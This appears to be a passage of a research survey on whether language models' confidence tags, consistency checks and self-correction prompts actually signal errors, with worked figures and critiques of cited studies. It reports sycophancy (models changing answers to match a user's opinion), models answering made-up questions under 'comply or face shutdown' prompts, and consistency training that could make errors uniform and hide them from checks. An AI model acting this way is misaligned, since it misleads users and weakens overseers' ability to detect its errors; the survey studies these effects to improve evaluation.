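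C3 has another weakness because it compares distributions. A model that splits evenly between two incompatible answers, both with and without the added sentences, would score a perfect 1, although at least half of its answers must be wrong. Repeating the original question would reveal the split. A C3 calculation already includes those repeated answers, so software can report how often these answers agree alongside C3 without collecting more.

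C3 needs 30 answers in each condition, or 60 per question, compared with one for a confidence tag. It also needs the neutral sentences and a model to decide which answers mean the same thing. The estimates settled after about 20 answers per condition, so 40 per question would probably be enough. Part of C3's lead over plain repetition might come from its extra 30 answers. The main comparison does not separate the effect of those answers from the effect of the changed context.

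### Contradictions among answers to different questions

Three answers can contradict one another even if any two of them are compatible. For example, a model might say that film A came before film B, B before C, and C before A.

Lin, Tao and colleagues used a program to search for such loops. They asked a model to compare every pair of 20 objects in both orders, for example by release date, and drew an arrow from the earlier object to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the program can put the objects in a line with all arrows pointing forward. The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backwards, divided by the largest number that could need reversing, which is 190 for 20 objects.

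For release dates of books, films and other works, the score was 3.7% for DeepSeek-R1, 4.2% for GPT-4o, 14.7% for o4-mini and 23.9% for Llama 3 8B. Here o4-mini contradicted itself more often than GPT-4o, even though it had spotted almost every contradiction in the fictional maps and GPT-4o had missed most of them. Noticing conflicts in supplied information is evidently a different skill from avoiding them in one's own answers.

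A program can find every loop from the arrows alone, so this check needs no second model to judge the wording. It works only for relations with strict rules, such as "before" or "north of". A model can also get a perfect score with false answers. The paper gives the example of a model that never contradicts itself but places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

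### Training models to be consistent

Most training rewards each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should also train models on the relations between answers. For example, a model might get the same question twice, once alone and once with a remark that reveals what the user believes. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, and only comparing them shows that the model changed its answer to please the user, which is known as sycophancy.

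In their framework, a function $\phi$ gives a pair of answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. One version of the training objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \Bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ rewards agreement with known correct data, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. The first term is essential. Without it, a model could get a perfect consistency score by giving the same answer to every question.

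Some evidence suggests that training a model on separate facts is not enough to make its answers consistent. Lin, Tao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the locations of US states. Its accuracy rose from about 27% to 96%, but its inconsistency when comparing the states' positions stayed at about 33%.

Penalising contradictions directly has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained two small vision models with a reward for correct answers and small deductions for faults, including contradictions. The share of answers with a contradiction was lower with the deductions than without them for the 4-billion-parameter model (11.0% against 13.8%), but higher for the 8-billion-parameter one (10.9% against 9.9%). This was a weak test of the idea. A contradiction lowered the reward by only 0.02 out of 1, and contradictions in wrong answers went unpenalised because every wrong answer scored zero.

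Training for consistency can also make errors harder to detect. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, gets it right four times and makes the same mistake the other six. Repeating the question reveals the disagreement, and software can then send the question to a person. Training that rewards agreement without checking the answer could easily lead the model to make that mistake every time and still pass every consistency check.

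The term for correct data protects against this only where someone knows the answer. On other questions, where people most need a warning, only the consistency term applies. Pres and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made models built to study sycophancy more sycophantic.

A developer can measure this drawback with questions that have known answers and are not used in training. Among the model's fully consistent answers, the developer tracks the share that are wrong. If that share rises after training, consistency has become a weaker sign of truth, even if the model contradicts itself less often.

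## Prompts that ask a model to correct itself

A correction prompt asks the model to replace a wrong answer, not just to tag its confidence or note a contradiction. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether its answer was right. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the instructions are usually very general. They state a goal, such as avoiding stereotypes, and do not mention any particular fault in the answer.

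### Noticing, locating and repairing

To correct an answer, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. In the train example, it has to suspect an error, trace it to the conversion of hours into minutes, and work out the correct figure, 155.

Tyen and colleagues (2024) report in the title of their paper that language models "cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location". *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) therefore uses software to find the errors and leaves only the correction to the model. The software checks each mathematical claim as the model writes it. If a claim fails, the software stops the model, discards any text after the faulty step, and adds a sentence that marks the line above as incorrect and gives the two values that should have been equal.

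Models seem especially poor at noticing errors in their own reasoning. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ-32B flagged its own flawed reasoning in 17.3% of trials, but another model's in 44.1%. The two sets of reasoning were different, so the other model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

Whether a model can correct a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classed 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, against 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors by the third round of review, while DeepSeek reached 20% in the first round and did not improve after that. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, in how they set up the problem. It tested only wrong answers, so it cannot show how many right answers the same prompts would have made wrong.

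### What a review prompt adds

Three frames are common.

```
Review: Read the question and your answer again. Then give a
final answer.

Critique: List any errors in your answer. Then write a corrected
answer.

Check questions: Write three questions that would test your answer.
Answer each one. Then give a final answer.
```

None of these prompts gives the model a new fact. The review frame lets the model do more computation with its whole first answer in view, rather than only the part written so far. The critique frame adds a list of faults that the revision can draw on, and also implies that there are faults to find. Check questions split one large judgement into smaller ones, such as how many minutes there are in two hours, which the model may get right even after getting the full answer wrong. They probably work best when the model can't see its first answer, because it might otherwise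 repeat the mistake.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used plain review for logic problems and word games, and added a written critique for harder reasoning questions.

### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. When prompted to review its answers, it corrects 20% of the 30 wrong ones and changes 10% of the 70 right ones to wrong ones. It gains 6 right answers and loses 7, so its score falls to 69. This happens even though it corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones, because it started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

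Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the general rule. If $a$ is the starting accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and $\gamma$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,\gamma.$$

Review helps only if

$$c > \frac{a}{1-a}\,\gamma.$$

In the example, $a/(1-a)$ is 7/3, so the model would need to repair more than 23.3% of its wrong answers to make up for spoiling 10% of the right ones. At a starting accuracy of 95%, the factor is 19, so a review that spoils more than 5.3% of the right answers lowers the score even if it repairs every wrong one.

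Repeating the review doesn't change this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) found that both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round for Llama 3 8B. With constant rates, accuracy approaches the level at which repairs and damage cancel out:

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+\gamma}.$$

For the example this is 0.2/0.3, or 66.7%. A second round would lower the score from 69% to 68.3%, and later rounds would bring it closer to 66.7%. A model that started at 50% with the same rates would rise towards the same level. If one model gains from review and another loses, the difference may therefore be due more to their starting scores than to how well they correct themselves.

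The repair rate also depends on both how often a system notices its mistakes and how often it fixes the ones it notices. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates the two for systems that revise an answer only when its confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose such a system flags 40% of the wrong answers and repairs half of those, and flags 20% of the right answers and spoils half of those. It again repairs 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. Halving the false alarms would raise the final score from 69 to 72.5, even if the model got no better at fixing mistakes.

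A report on a correction prompt should therefore give the starting accuracy and the rates at which wrong answers are repaired and right ones spoiled. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), a model's score rose from 124 right answers out of 200 to 126 with one kind of automatic feedback and 125 with a narrower kind. The fuller feedback led to five repairs and three spoiled answers, and the narrower feedback to one repair and none spoiled. The final scores alone don't show this difference in spoiled answers, though it could be due to chance.

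Formatting can inflate the repair rate too. If software can't read a correct answer the first time, a review that only fixes the format will count as a repair. *The Calibration Floor*, which studied models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters, warns that this can be mistaken for self-correction.

### Early results without outside feedback

The best-known early result was negative. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. As Reitich points out, these totals are little evidence of how well the model repaired its errors. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of them, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right answers.

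When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to keep GPT-4 from revising right answers, the score rose to 195. GPT-4 corrected four answers, but only after the researchers had used the key to identify which ones were wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues (2024) then surveyed the field and, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Results were better when the goal was to change the tone or content of a text. Liu, Mao and colleagues reported steady gains on tasks such as making text less toxic, but they left out reasoning tasks because researchers disagreed about whether self-correction helped there.

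### What recent models gain from review

These findings do not hold for every recent model. Stav and colleagues tested five model groups and found higher average scores after review on all their benchmarks. They report repairs and damage as shares of all questions. Dividing by the number of wrong and right first answers gives the rates in this selection:

| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
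|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| HLE multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| HLE multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

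SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula, so a model has a dependable way to notice errors. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions. Only the two changes on SAT in the table were statistically significant. Across the BBEH tasks, review helped more where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, based on ratings by two other models).

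Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to improve slightly on HLE, but after review it was right on only 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and on 12% of those it had first answered incorrectly. These two rates would be equal if the model had ignored its first answers and guessed again, and it seems to have done something close to that. DeepSeek V3.1 improved significantly on HLE, from 13.5% to 20.0%, but it also changed well over half of its few right answers to wrong ones.

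Stav and colleagues did not compare review with simply asking the question again, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

The stronger Gemini models gained only modestly on BBEH and HLE. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives the same explanation for DeepSeek-V3's small gains, but it did not test this explanation because it ran its reasoning models only without added correction steps.

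### Why a visible revision is weak evidence

Reasoning models often appear to correct themselves by writing "wait" and going back over a step. They do this slightly more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. By one measure in *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), models backtracked in nearly 100% of wrong solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and in 93% to 96% of correct ones.

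A model can also recover from an error without showing the correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the models reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in their visible reasoning, and they visibly corrected it in fewer than 6% of cases.

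Models learn to write "wait" mostly from training text. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 models built from base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised their accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote "wait".

In models that use it, "wait" is some evidence of a preceding error. One version of OLMo-3 7B wrote "wait" within two sentences 73.7% of the time after Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error, and 25.4% of the time when there was no error. At these rates, if one passage in ten contained a mistake, only about a quarter of the passages followed by "wait" would contain one.

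If a model often changes its answers when asked to review them, the review may be making them worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the word game Codenames, a review prompt made it replace its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't produce the right answer, or because it can but doesn't recheck. To separate these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. One model ended its turn without comment in the first version and corrected the sum in the second.

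The benchmark, which Tsui has since revised, has 286 very simple questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which models made the mistakes themselves. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's text})}.$$

On the GSM8K set, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 65.5% of the time when the error was in its own text and 97.4% when it was in the user's. Its blind spot was therefore $1 - 0.655/0.974$, or 32.8%. The model's blind spot averaged 41.4% over all three sets, compared with 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off.

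Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's text. This reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average. Their average accuracy was as follows:

| Position of the error | Simple questions | GSM8K solutions | PRM800K solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's text, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

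The models could clearly repair these errors. But the two versions differ in more than the source of the mistake. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just written a complete answer can stop, although "Wait" makes that unlikely. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation. The option to stop might explain why Claude Sonnet 4 had its largest blind spot, 57.2%, on the simplest questions, where the planted text is already a finished answer.

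The effect was also much smaller for mistakes the models had really made. Tsui took errors that three small Qwen and Llama models had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, which Tsui treats as a minimum for the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. *Cross-Context Review* similarly recommends reviewing an answer in a new session, where it arrives as outside text, but it did not measure the blind spot directly.

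### Explanations for the blind spot

Tsui's main explanation is that ordinary training data contains few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. In five widely used sets of training conversations, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

In an experiment that supports this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning text, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the GSM8K set, the model's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the errors were in its own text, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when they were in the user's text. This drop also shrinks the blind spot, so the ratio should always be reported with both accuracies.

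The clearest change that reasoning models brought is that their blind spots were small or even negative. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90.8% on errors in its own text, against 56.7% for the related DeepSeek-V3, and adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2%. Kou and colleagues also traced the habit of writing "wait" to training on reasoning text. Developers had trained 14 models on such text, starting from base models that lacked the word, and 13 of them wrote it regularly.

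Tsui also altered activations in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, shifting them towards the pattern produced by user-supplied errors. With a moderate shift, Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K set rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work largely through another mechanism.

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical account. They describe how a small disturbance in the activations passes from token to token, and summarise its growth in a number $\rho$. If $\rho$ is below 1, the disturbance dies out. Their theorem says that the blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \ge 1$, and that a word such as "Wait" restores correction when its relative effect on the activations,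 $\kappa$, satisfies

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

The paper's account doesn't explain why "Wait" works. For Llama 3 8B, the paper estimates $\rho$ at 1.31, which puts the threshold for $\kappa$ at −0.13. Since $\kappa$ can't be negative, any word would exceed it. The paper calls the threshold vacuous when $\rho \ge 1$, but its theorem allows a blind spot only in that range. To match Tsui's result for "Wait", it uses a $\rho$ of 0.95, where there should be no blind spot to remove. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, with $\kappa$ below the threshold.

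The theory also fits Tsui's experiment poorly because it treats a model's own error as a disturbance in the activations and a user's error as text, whereas Tsui inserted both as text. The paper proposing the theory gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four language models without any correction, but its separate figures for those models average 35.7%.

### Whether "Wait" detects errors or announces them

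Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, so a model could do well by treating "Wait" as a sign that its last statement was wrong and changing it without checking. A test would need to add "Wait" to correct answers too to distinguish this from real error detection.

Kou and colleagues tested whether "Wait," leads OLMo-3 7B to revise correct steps by inserting either it or the neutral "Next," after them. Revisions were about 15 percentage points more common after "Wait," when one model judged them, and about 6 points more common when a second model did. But the first judge had detected only 27% of the revisions that people identified in a sample. A separate test, which looked for changed numbers, found no difference between the words, but another model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes that this test had flagged. Kou and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. They also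 measured revisions of single steps, so the study doesn't show how often "Wait" turns a right final answer into a wrong one.

Simply telling a model that it has made an error can do harm. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. This lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points at an early stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points after later preference training, compared with a neutral request to review the answer. Theron's inserted low-confidence tags likewise led models to treat sound steps as doubtful, as well as faulty ones.

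The length allowed for a reply may affect whether a model checks its answer before changing it. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied how models respond when a user challenges their answers, and trained a classifier on Qwen3-4B's activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the classifier also predicted which right answers the model would abandon (AUROC 0.59 to 0.67), but with 1,024 tokens it did no better than chance at this. With little room to reason, the model seems to have tended to give way under pressure whether its answer was right or wrong, which is a reason to allow more than one line in a correction field.

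Under the accounting rule, "Wait" can stop being useful even if it makes only a small share of right answers wrong. On the GSM8K set, it raised the share of errors that models repaired by 61.3 points. For a model that starts with 95% of its answers right, spoiling 3.2% of those would cancel the entire gain. Planted errors are probably easier to repair than a model's own. If "Wait" repaired only 10% of the model's real mistakes, spoiling about 0.5% of its right answers would cancel the gain.

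## Testing whether a reliability signal is valid

A confidence tag, a contradiction flag or a proposed correction can look like a useful warning without separating right answers from wrong ones. Six questions help to decide whether anyone should rely on such a signal:

1. Does the signal vary from one answer to the next?
2. Does it differ between right and wrong answers?
3. Does it predict errors better than something trivial, such as the length of the answer?
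4. Does it still work after a change of wording or task?
5. Does asking for it make the answers worse?
6. Does acting on it lead to better decisions?

The easiest checks come first, starting with whether the signal varies between answers. A tag that reads 95% on every answer fails this check and needs no further testing.

### A screen borrowed from clinical questionnaires

Psychologists have a similar problem with personality questionnaires. A person who answers "true" to every statement still gets a score on every trait, but those scores don't measure the person's traits. Questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 therefore include validity scales, which detect fixed patterns of answering, and psychologists check these scales before interpreting the other scores.

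Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, adapted this check to language models. The first version appeared in April and a corrected one in November. The screen sorts a model's answers into a two-by-two table:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | $a$ | $b$ |
| Low confidence | $c$ | $d$ |

Three indices, named after clinical scales, summarise the table:

$$L = \frac{b}{b+d}, \qquad F_p = \frac{c}{a+c}, \qquad \mathrm{RBS} = F_p - (1-L).$$

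$L$ is the share of wrong answers that got high confidence, and $F_p$ is the share of right answers that got low confidence. RBS is $F_p$ minus the share of wrong answers that got low confidence. It should be negative, because low confidence is more common on wrong answers when the signal is useful. An RBS of zero means low confidence is equally common on right and wrong answers, so the signal doesn't help tell them apart. A positive RBS means low confidence is more common on right answers.

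Under the November rules, a signal is Invalid if $L$ is at least 0.95, $F_p$ is at least 0.50 or RBS is above zero, provided there are enough answers to rule out a borderline result. It is Valid only if the 95% confidence interval for RBS lies entirely below zero. Most other signals are Indeterminate.

Suppose two models each give 350 right and 150 wrong answers.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
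| High confidence on right answers | 345 | 300 |
| High confidence on wrong answers | 146 | 70 |
| Share of answers in the larger confidence category | 98.2% | 74.0% |
| $L$ | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| $F_p$ | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| RBS | −0.01 | −0.39 |
| Verdict | Invalid | Valid |

A reviewer who checks every low-confidence answer from Model D will read nine answers, which contain only 4 of the 150 errors. For Model E, the reviewer will read 130 answers containing 80 errors, about twice the 39 expected in a random selection of 130.

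Under Cacioli's April rules, Model D failed immediately because more than 95% of its answers fell into one category. In the November version this is only a warning, although Model D still fails on $L$. The change makes sense, because a very accurate model can have most of its answers in one category and still have an excellent signal. For example, if a model gives high confidence to 970 right answers and low confidence to its 30 errors, 97% of its answers are in one category, but its confidence separates right answers from errors perfectly.

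### What can change the verdict

The screen can't classify a model as Invalid on $L$ with fewer than 35 errors, even if the model gives high confidence to every one. At an $L$ of exactly 0.95, the screen needs 139 errors. A model that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 700 questions to make 35 errors.

Cacioli ran the November screen on the 20 models that had taken the keep-or-withdraw test, using the test's 452 two-option questions. Fifteen passed, four were Indeterminate and one failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which looks like blanket confidence, but 24 errors were too few to establish it. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

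When models report confidence as a percentage, whether they pass also depends on the cut-off for "high confidence". With a cut-off of 50, 24 of the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas failed because almost all their tags were above it. At cut-offs between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of them passed. But a pass may mean little, since Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, which is practically chance. Trying several cut-offs and reporting the best one makes it easier for a useless signal to pass, so researchers should choose the cut-off in advance, ideally the one the finished system will use.

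Mistakes in the data can also produce a false verdict. Cacioli's earlier analysis included the test's 72 free-text questions, and DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of them. The software recorded most of these refusals as confident answers and scored them as errors, so R1 seemed to be most confident when it was wrong. Simple text matching also marked many right answers wrong, for example because they used different notation. By Cacioli's count, nearly half of the free-text answers marked wrong were correct.

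### Seven small models that failed

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the April rules to seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100%. The software always picked the most probable next token.

Cacioli preregistered two predictions, that on average more than 60% of answers would carry a confidence of at least 95%, and that at least four of the seven models would fail the screen. The average share of such answers was 91.7%, with a range from 72.4% to 96.8%, and all seven models failed. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50%.

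Yet AUROC was above chance for every model, between 0.53 and 0.68. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives 350 right and 150 wrong answers. It writes 95% on 343 of the right ones and 120 of the wrong ones, and 60% on the rest. Nearly 93% of the answers then have the same tag, but AUROC is 0.59 because the 60% tags fall mostly on errors. The score is above chance only because of those 37 low tags. The other 463 answers include 120 errors, but they all have the same tag, so the tags can't help a reader choose which of them to check first.

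Cacioli's conclusion that a system cannot act on a signal that is the same for 97% of inputs is slightly too strong. In the example, 30 of the 37 low tags mark errors, so checking those answers would be worthwhile, although it would miss 80% of the errors. A cut-off of 50 also treats 60% and 95% the same, and judging by the November results, some of the seven models might pass with a higher cut-off. One model had an $L$ of 0.949, just under the limit, and failed only because of the one-category rule that Cacioli later dropped.

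The high rate of near-maximum confidence does not depend on the screen's rules, but Cacioli measured it with only one short prompt and notes that a model that failed the screen might pass with a richer prompt. The study also covers only trivia and models of up to 9 billion parameters.

### Whether passing the screen predicts usefulness

Passing the screen would mean more if it predicted how well a signal works in practice. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, April 2026) reported an average AUROC of 0.357 for three models that failed the screen and 0.624 for 14 that passed.

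Those figures no longer support the claim. Two of the three failing models scored 0.522 and 0.518, close to chance. The third, DeepSeek-R1, pulled the average down with a score of 0.031, largely because the software counted its refusals as confident errors. In the corrected analysis, only R1 fails, and its AUROC of 0.319 is based on only six wrong answers.

The comparison was also close to circular, because Cacioli calculated the verdicts and the AUROC from the same answers and largely the same decisions. For a signal with only two values,

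$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1-\mathrm{RBS}}{2},$$

so a strongly negative RBS guarantees a high AUROC. The April scores also used a second decision, whether the model would bet on its answer, but this only partly separated the two measures. Cacioli withdrew the claim in November.

Results on new questions are better evidence of validity. Twenty models stated their confidence as percentages on two samples of MMLU questions with little overlap, and their AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88. A model's ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct can therefore carry over to similar questions with the same prompt, though in the atlas it did not carry over between percentages and keep-or-withdraw decisions.

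### Comparing the signal with simple predictors

A signal that passes the screen may still add nothing to simpler predictors. In Theron's experiments, a reasoning step's position in the sequence predicted errors better than the models' confidence tags did. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), the length of a model's solutions correlated more strongly with problem difficulty than the models' stated confidence did, with a rank correlation of 0.62 on HARP, a set of mathematics problems. Difficulty is not the same as correctness, but a study that leaves out length can't show whether a tag adds information beyond what length provides.

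A signal can also predict errors well by itself and still add almost nothing to another predictor. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), Gemini's stated confidence on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.751, but adding it to a predictor based on the model's reasoning raised that predictor's AUROC by only 0.002. For Claude, adding stated confidence raised AUROC by 0.112 on MMLU-Pro and by 0.006 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

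Stated confidence sometimes helps predict correctness even after accounting for prompt length. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), adding it raised the explained share of variation in correctness by 0.061. The models' ratings of effort raised it more, by 0.097, so confidence may not be the best thing to ask for.

### Changing the words without changing the guidance

Xia and colleagues showed that rewording a confidence request can change the number a model reports. Rewording can also change whether the model passes a screen. Cacioli reanalysed data that Yang, Tsai and Yamada had released on 11 models, 10 benchmarks and 17 ways of prompting. With a cut-off of 90%, the share of model and benchmark pairs that failed the screen ranged from 19% to 60%, depending on the prompt.

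Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 models and found that criticism, approval and irrelevant text before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the models' answer probabilities. If a new frame changes the tags, the cause may therefore be the presence of extra text rather than its content.

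This matters most for frames that explain where a model should be doubtful. A frame that talks a lot about doubt may simply make the model express more of it, an effect called priming. To control for this, a study needs a second frame that talks about doubt just as much but doesn't say where doubt belongs. For example:

```
Guided frame:
Some statements in an answer may be doubtful. Mark a statement
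[Doubtful] if it gives an exact date, number or quotation that
the supplied text does not contain.
```

Control frame:
Some statements in an answer may be doubtful. Mark a statement
[Doubtful] wherever that seems right to you, and leave all the
other statements exactly as they are.
```

The two frames are the same length and mention doubt equally often. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used a similar control in research on persuasion. Its control prompts left out the guidance on persuasion strategies but were at least as long as the prompts under test. It also used several paraphrases so that the result would not depend on one wording.

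Suppose that the answers contain 100 wrong and 100 right statements and the frames give these invented results:

| Frame | Wrong statements marked | Right statements marked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain frame with a [Doubtful] tag | 10 | 5 |
| Control frame | 40 | 35 |
| Guided frame | 45 | 10 |

The guided frame finds 35 more errors than the plain frame, but the control frame finds 30 more without any guidance, so the guidance adds only 5. Its main effect is to reduce false alarms, from 35 with the control frame to 10 with the guided frame. Without the control frame, we couldn't identify this as the main effect.

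In a demonstration from March 2026, IvY (2026), a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum, did not test whether the reliability signal was valid. IvY's "mirror prompt" described kinds of question on which a model supposedly cannot distinguish remembering from making things up, and told the model to mark its answers to them. The model marked four of five answers, while a copy with a generic prompt marked none.

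IvY argues that priming would have led the model to mark the fifth answer too, because the question was whether it was the same AI that had answered a question the day before. One unmarked answer is weak evidence against priming. IvY acknowledges that a proper test needs a control prompt with a similar amount of language about uncertainty but no indication of where uncertainty belongs, and that nobody had run one. The marks also did not correspond to known errors, and IvY calls some of the unmarked answers from the generic prompt accurate.

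### Instructions that forbid doubt

A prompt can also suppress a signal. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports that a model's performance collapsed when instructions forced it to comply, and that removing those instructions restored performance even when the prompt still contained a threat.

A follow-up experiment with 5,470 evaluations of eight models looked for the point at which this happens. The questions were about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an invented country, so the correct response was to decline to answer. The main results came from tests with five increasingly forceful system prompts.

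| System prompt | Share of responses that correctly declined |
|---|---|
| No pressure to answer | 87.6% |
| Try to answer, even when uncertain | 90.7% |
| Answer directly and never say "I don't know" | 64.7% |
| Always answer and never refuse | 53.7% |
| Comply or face shutdown | 51.5% |

Encouraging the models to answer had little effect. The largest drop, 26 points, came when the prompt first forbade them to say "I don't know". That prompt also introduced a demand for direct answers, so the ban may not account for the whole drop. Separating the two effects would take two more prompts, one with only the demand and one with only the ban.

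The average also combines very different results from individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined every time, without pressure and when told never to refuse, whereas Mistral Large's rate fell from 97.8% to 35.6%. Automatic scoring adds some uncertainty, since the two scoring methods agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Anyone testing a confidence or doubt tag should read the whole prompt, including any general instructions from the company that runs the system. If those instructions forbid refusals, a lack of expressed doubt is weak evidence that the answers are reliable.

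### Suggestions from the user

A user's opinion can also shift the probability a model states. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because another person's view can be evidence. To separate reasonable shifts from a tendency to please the user, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of each prompt, which contained no opinion, an opinion attributed to a third person, or the same opinion attributed to the user. The models estimated the probability of outcomes such as a successful negotiation, or of an action being morally acceptable.

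The table shows the shift towards the stated opinion in log odds, where 0 means no change.

| Model | Shift after a third person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion was the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 1.16 would move a probability from 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.07 would move it to about 52%. The third person's opinion is an important control for GPT-4o mini. Comparing only the prompts with no opinion and the prompts with the user's opinion would give a shift of 0.40. Only 0.08 remains after the control, so without it the model would seem far more deferential to the user.

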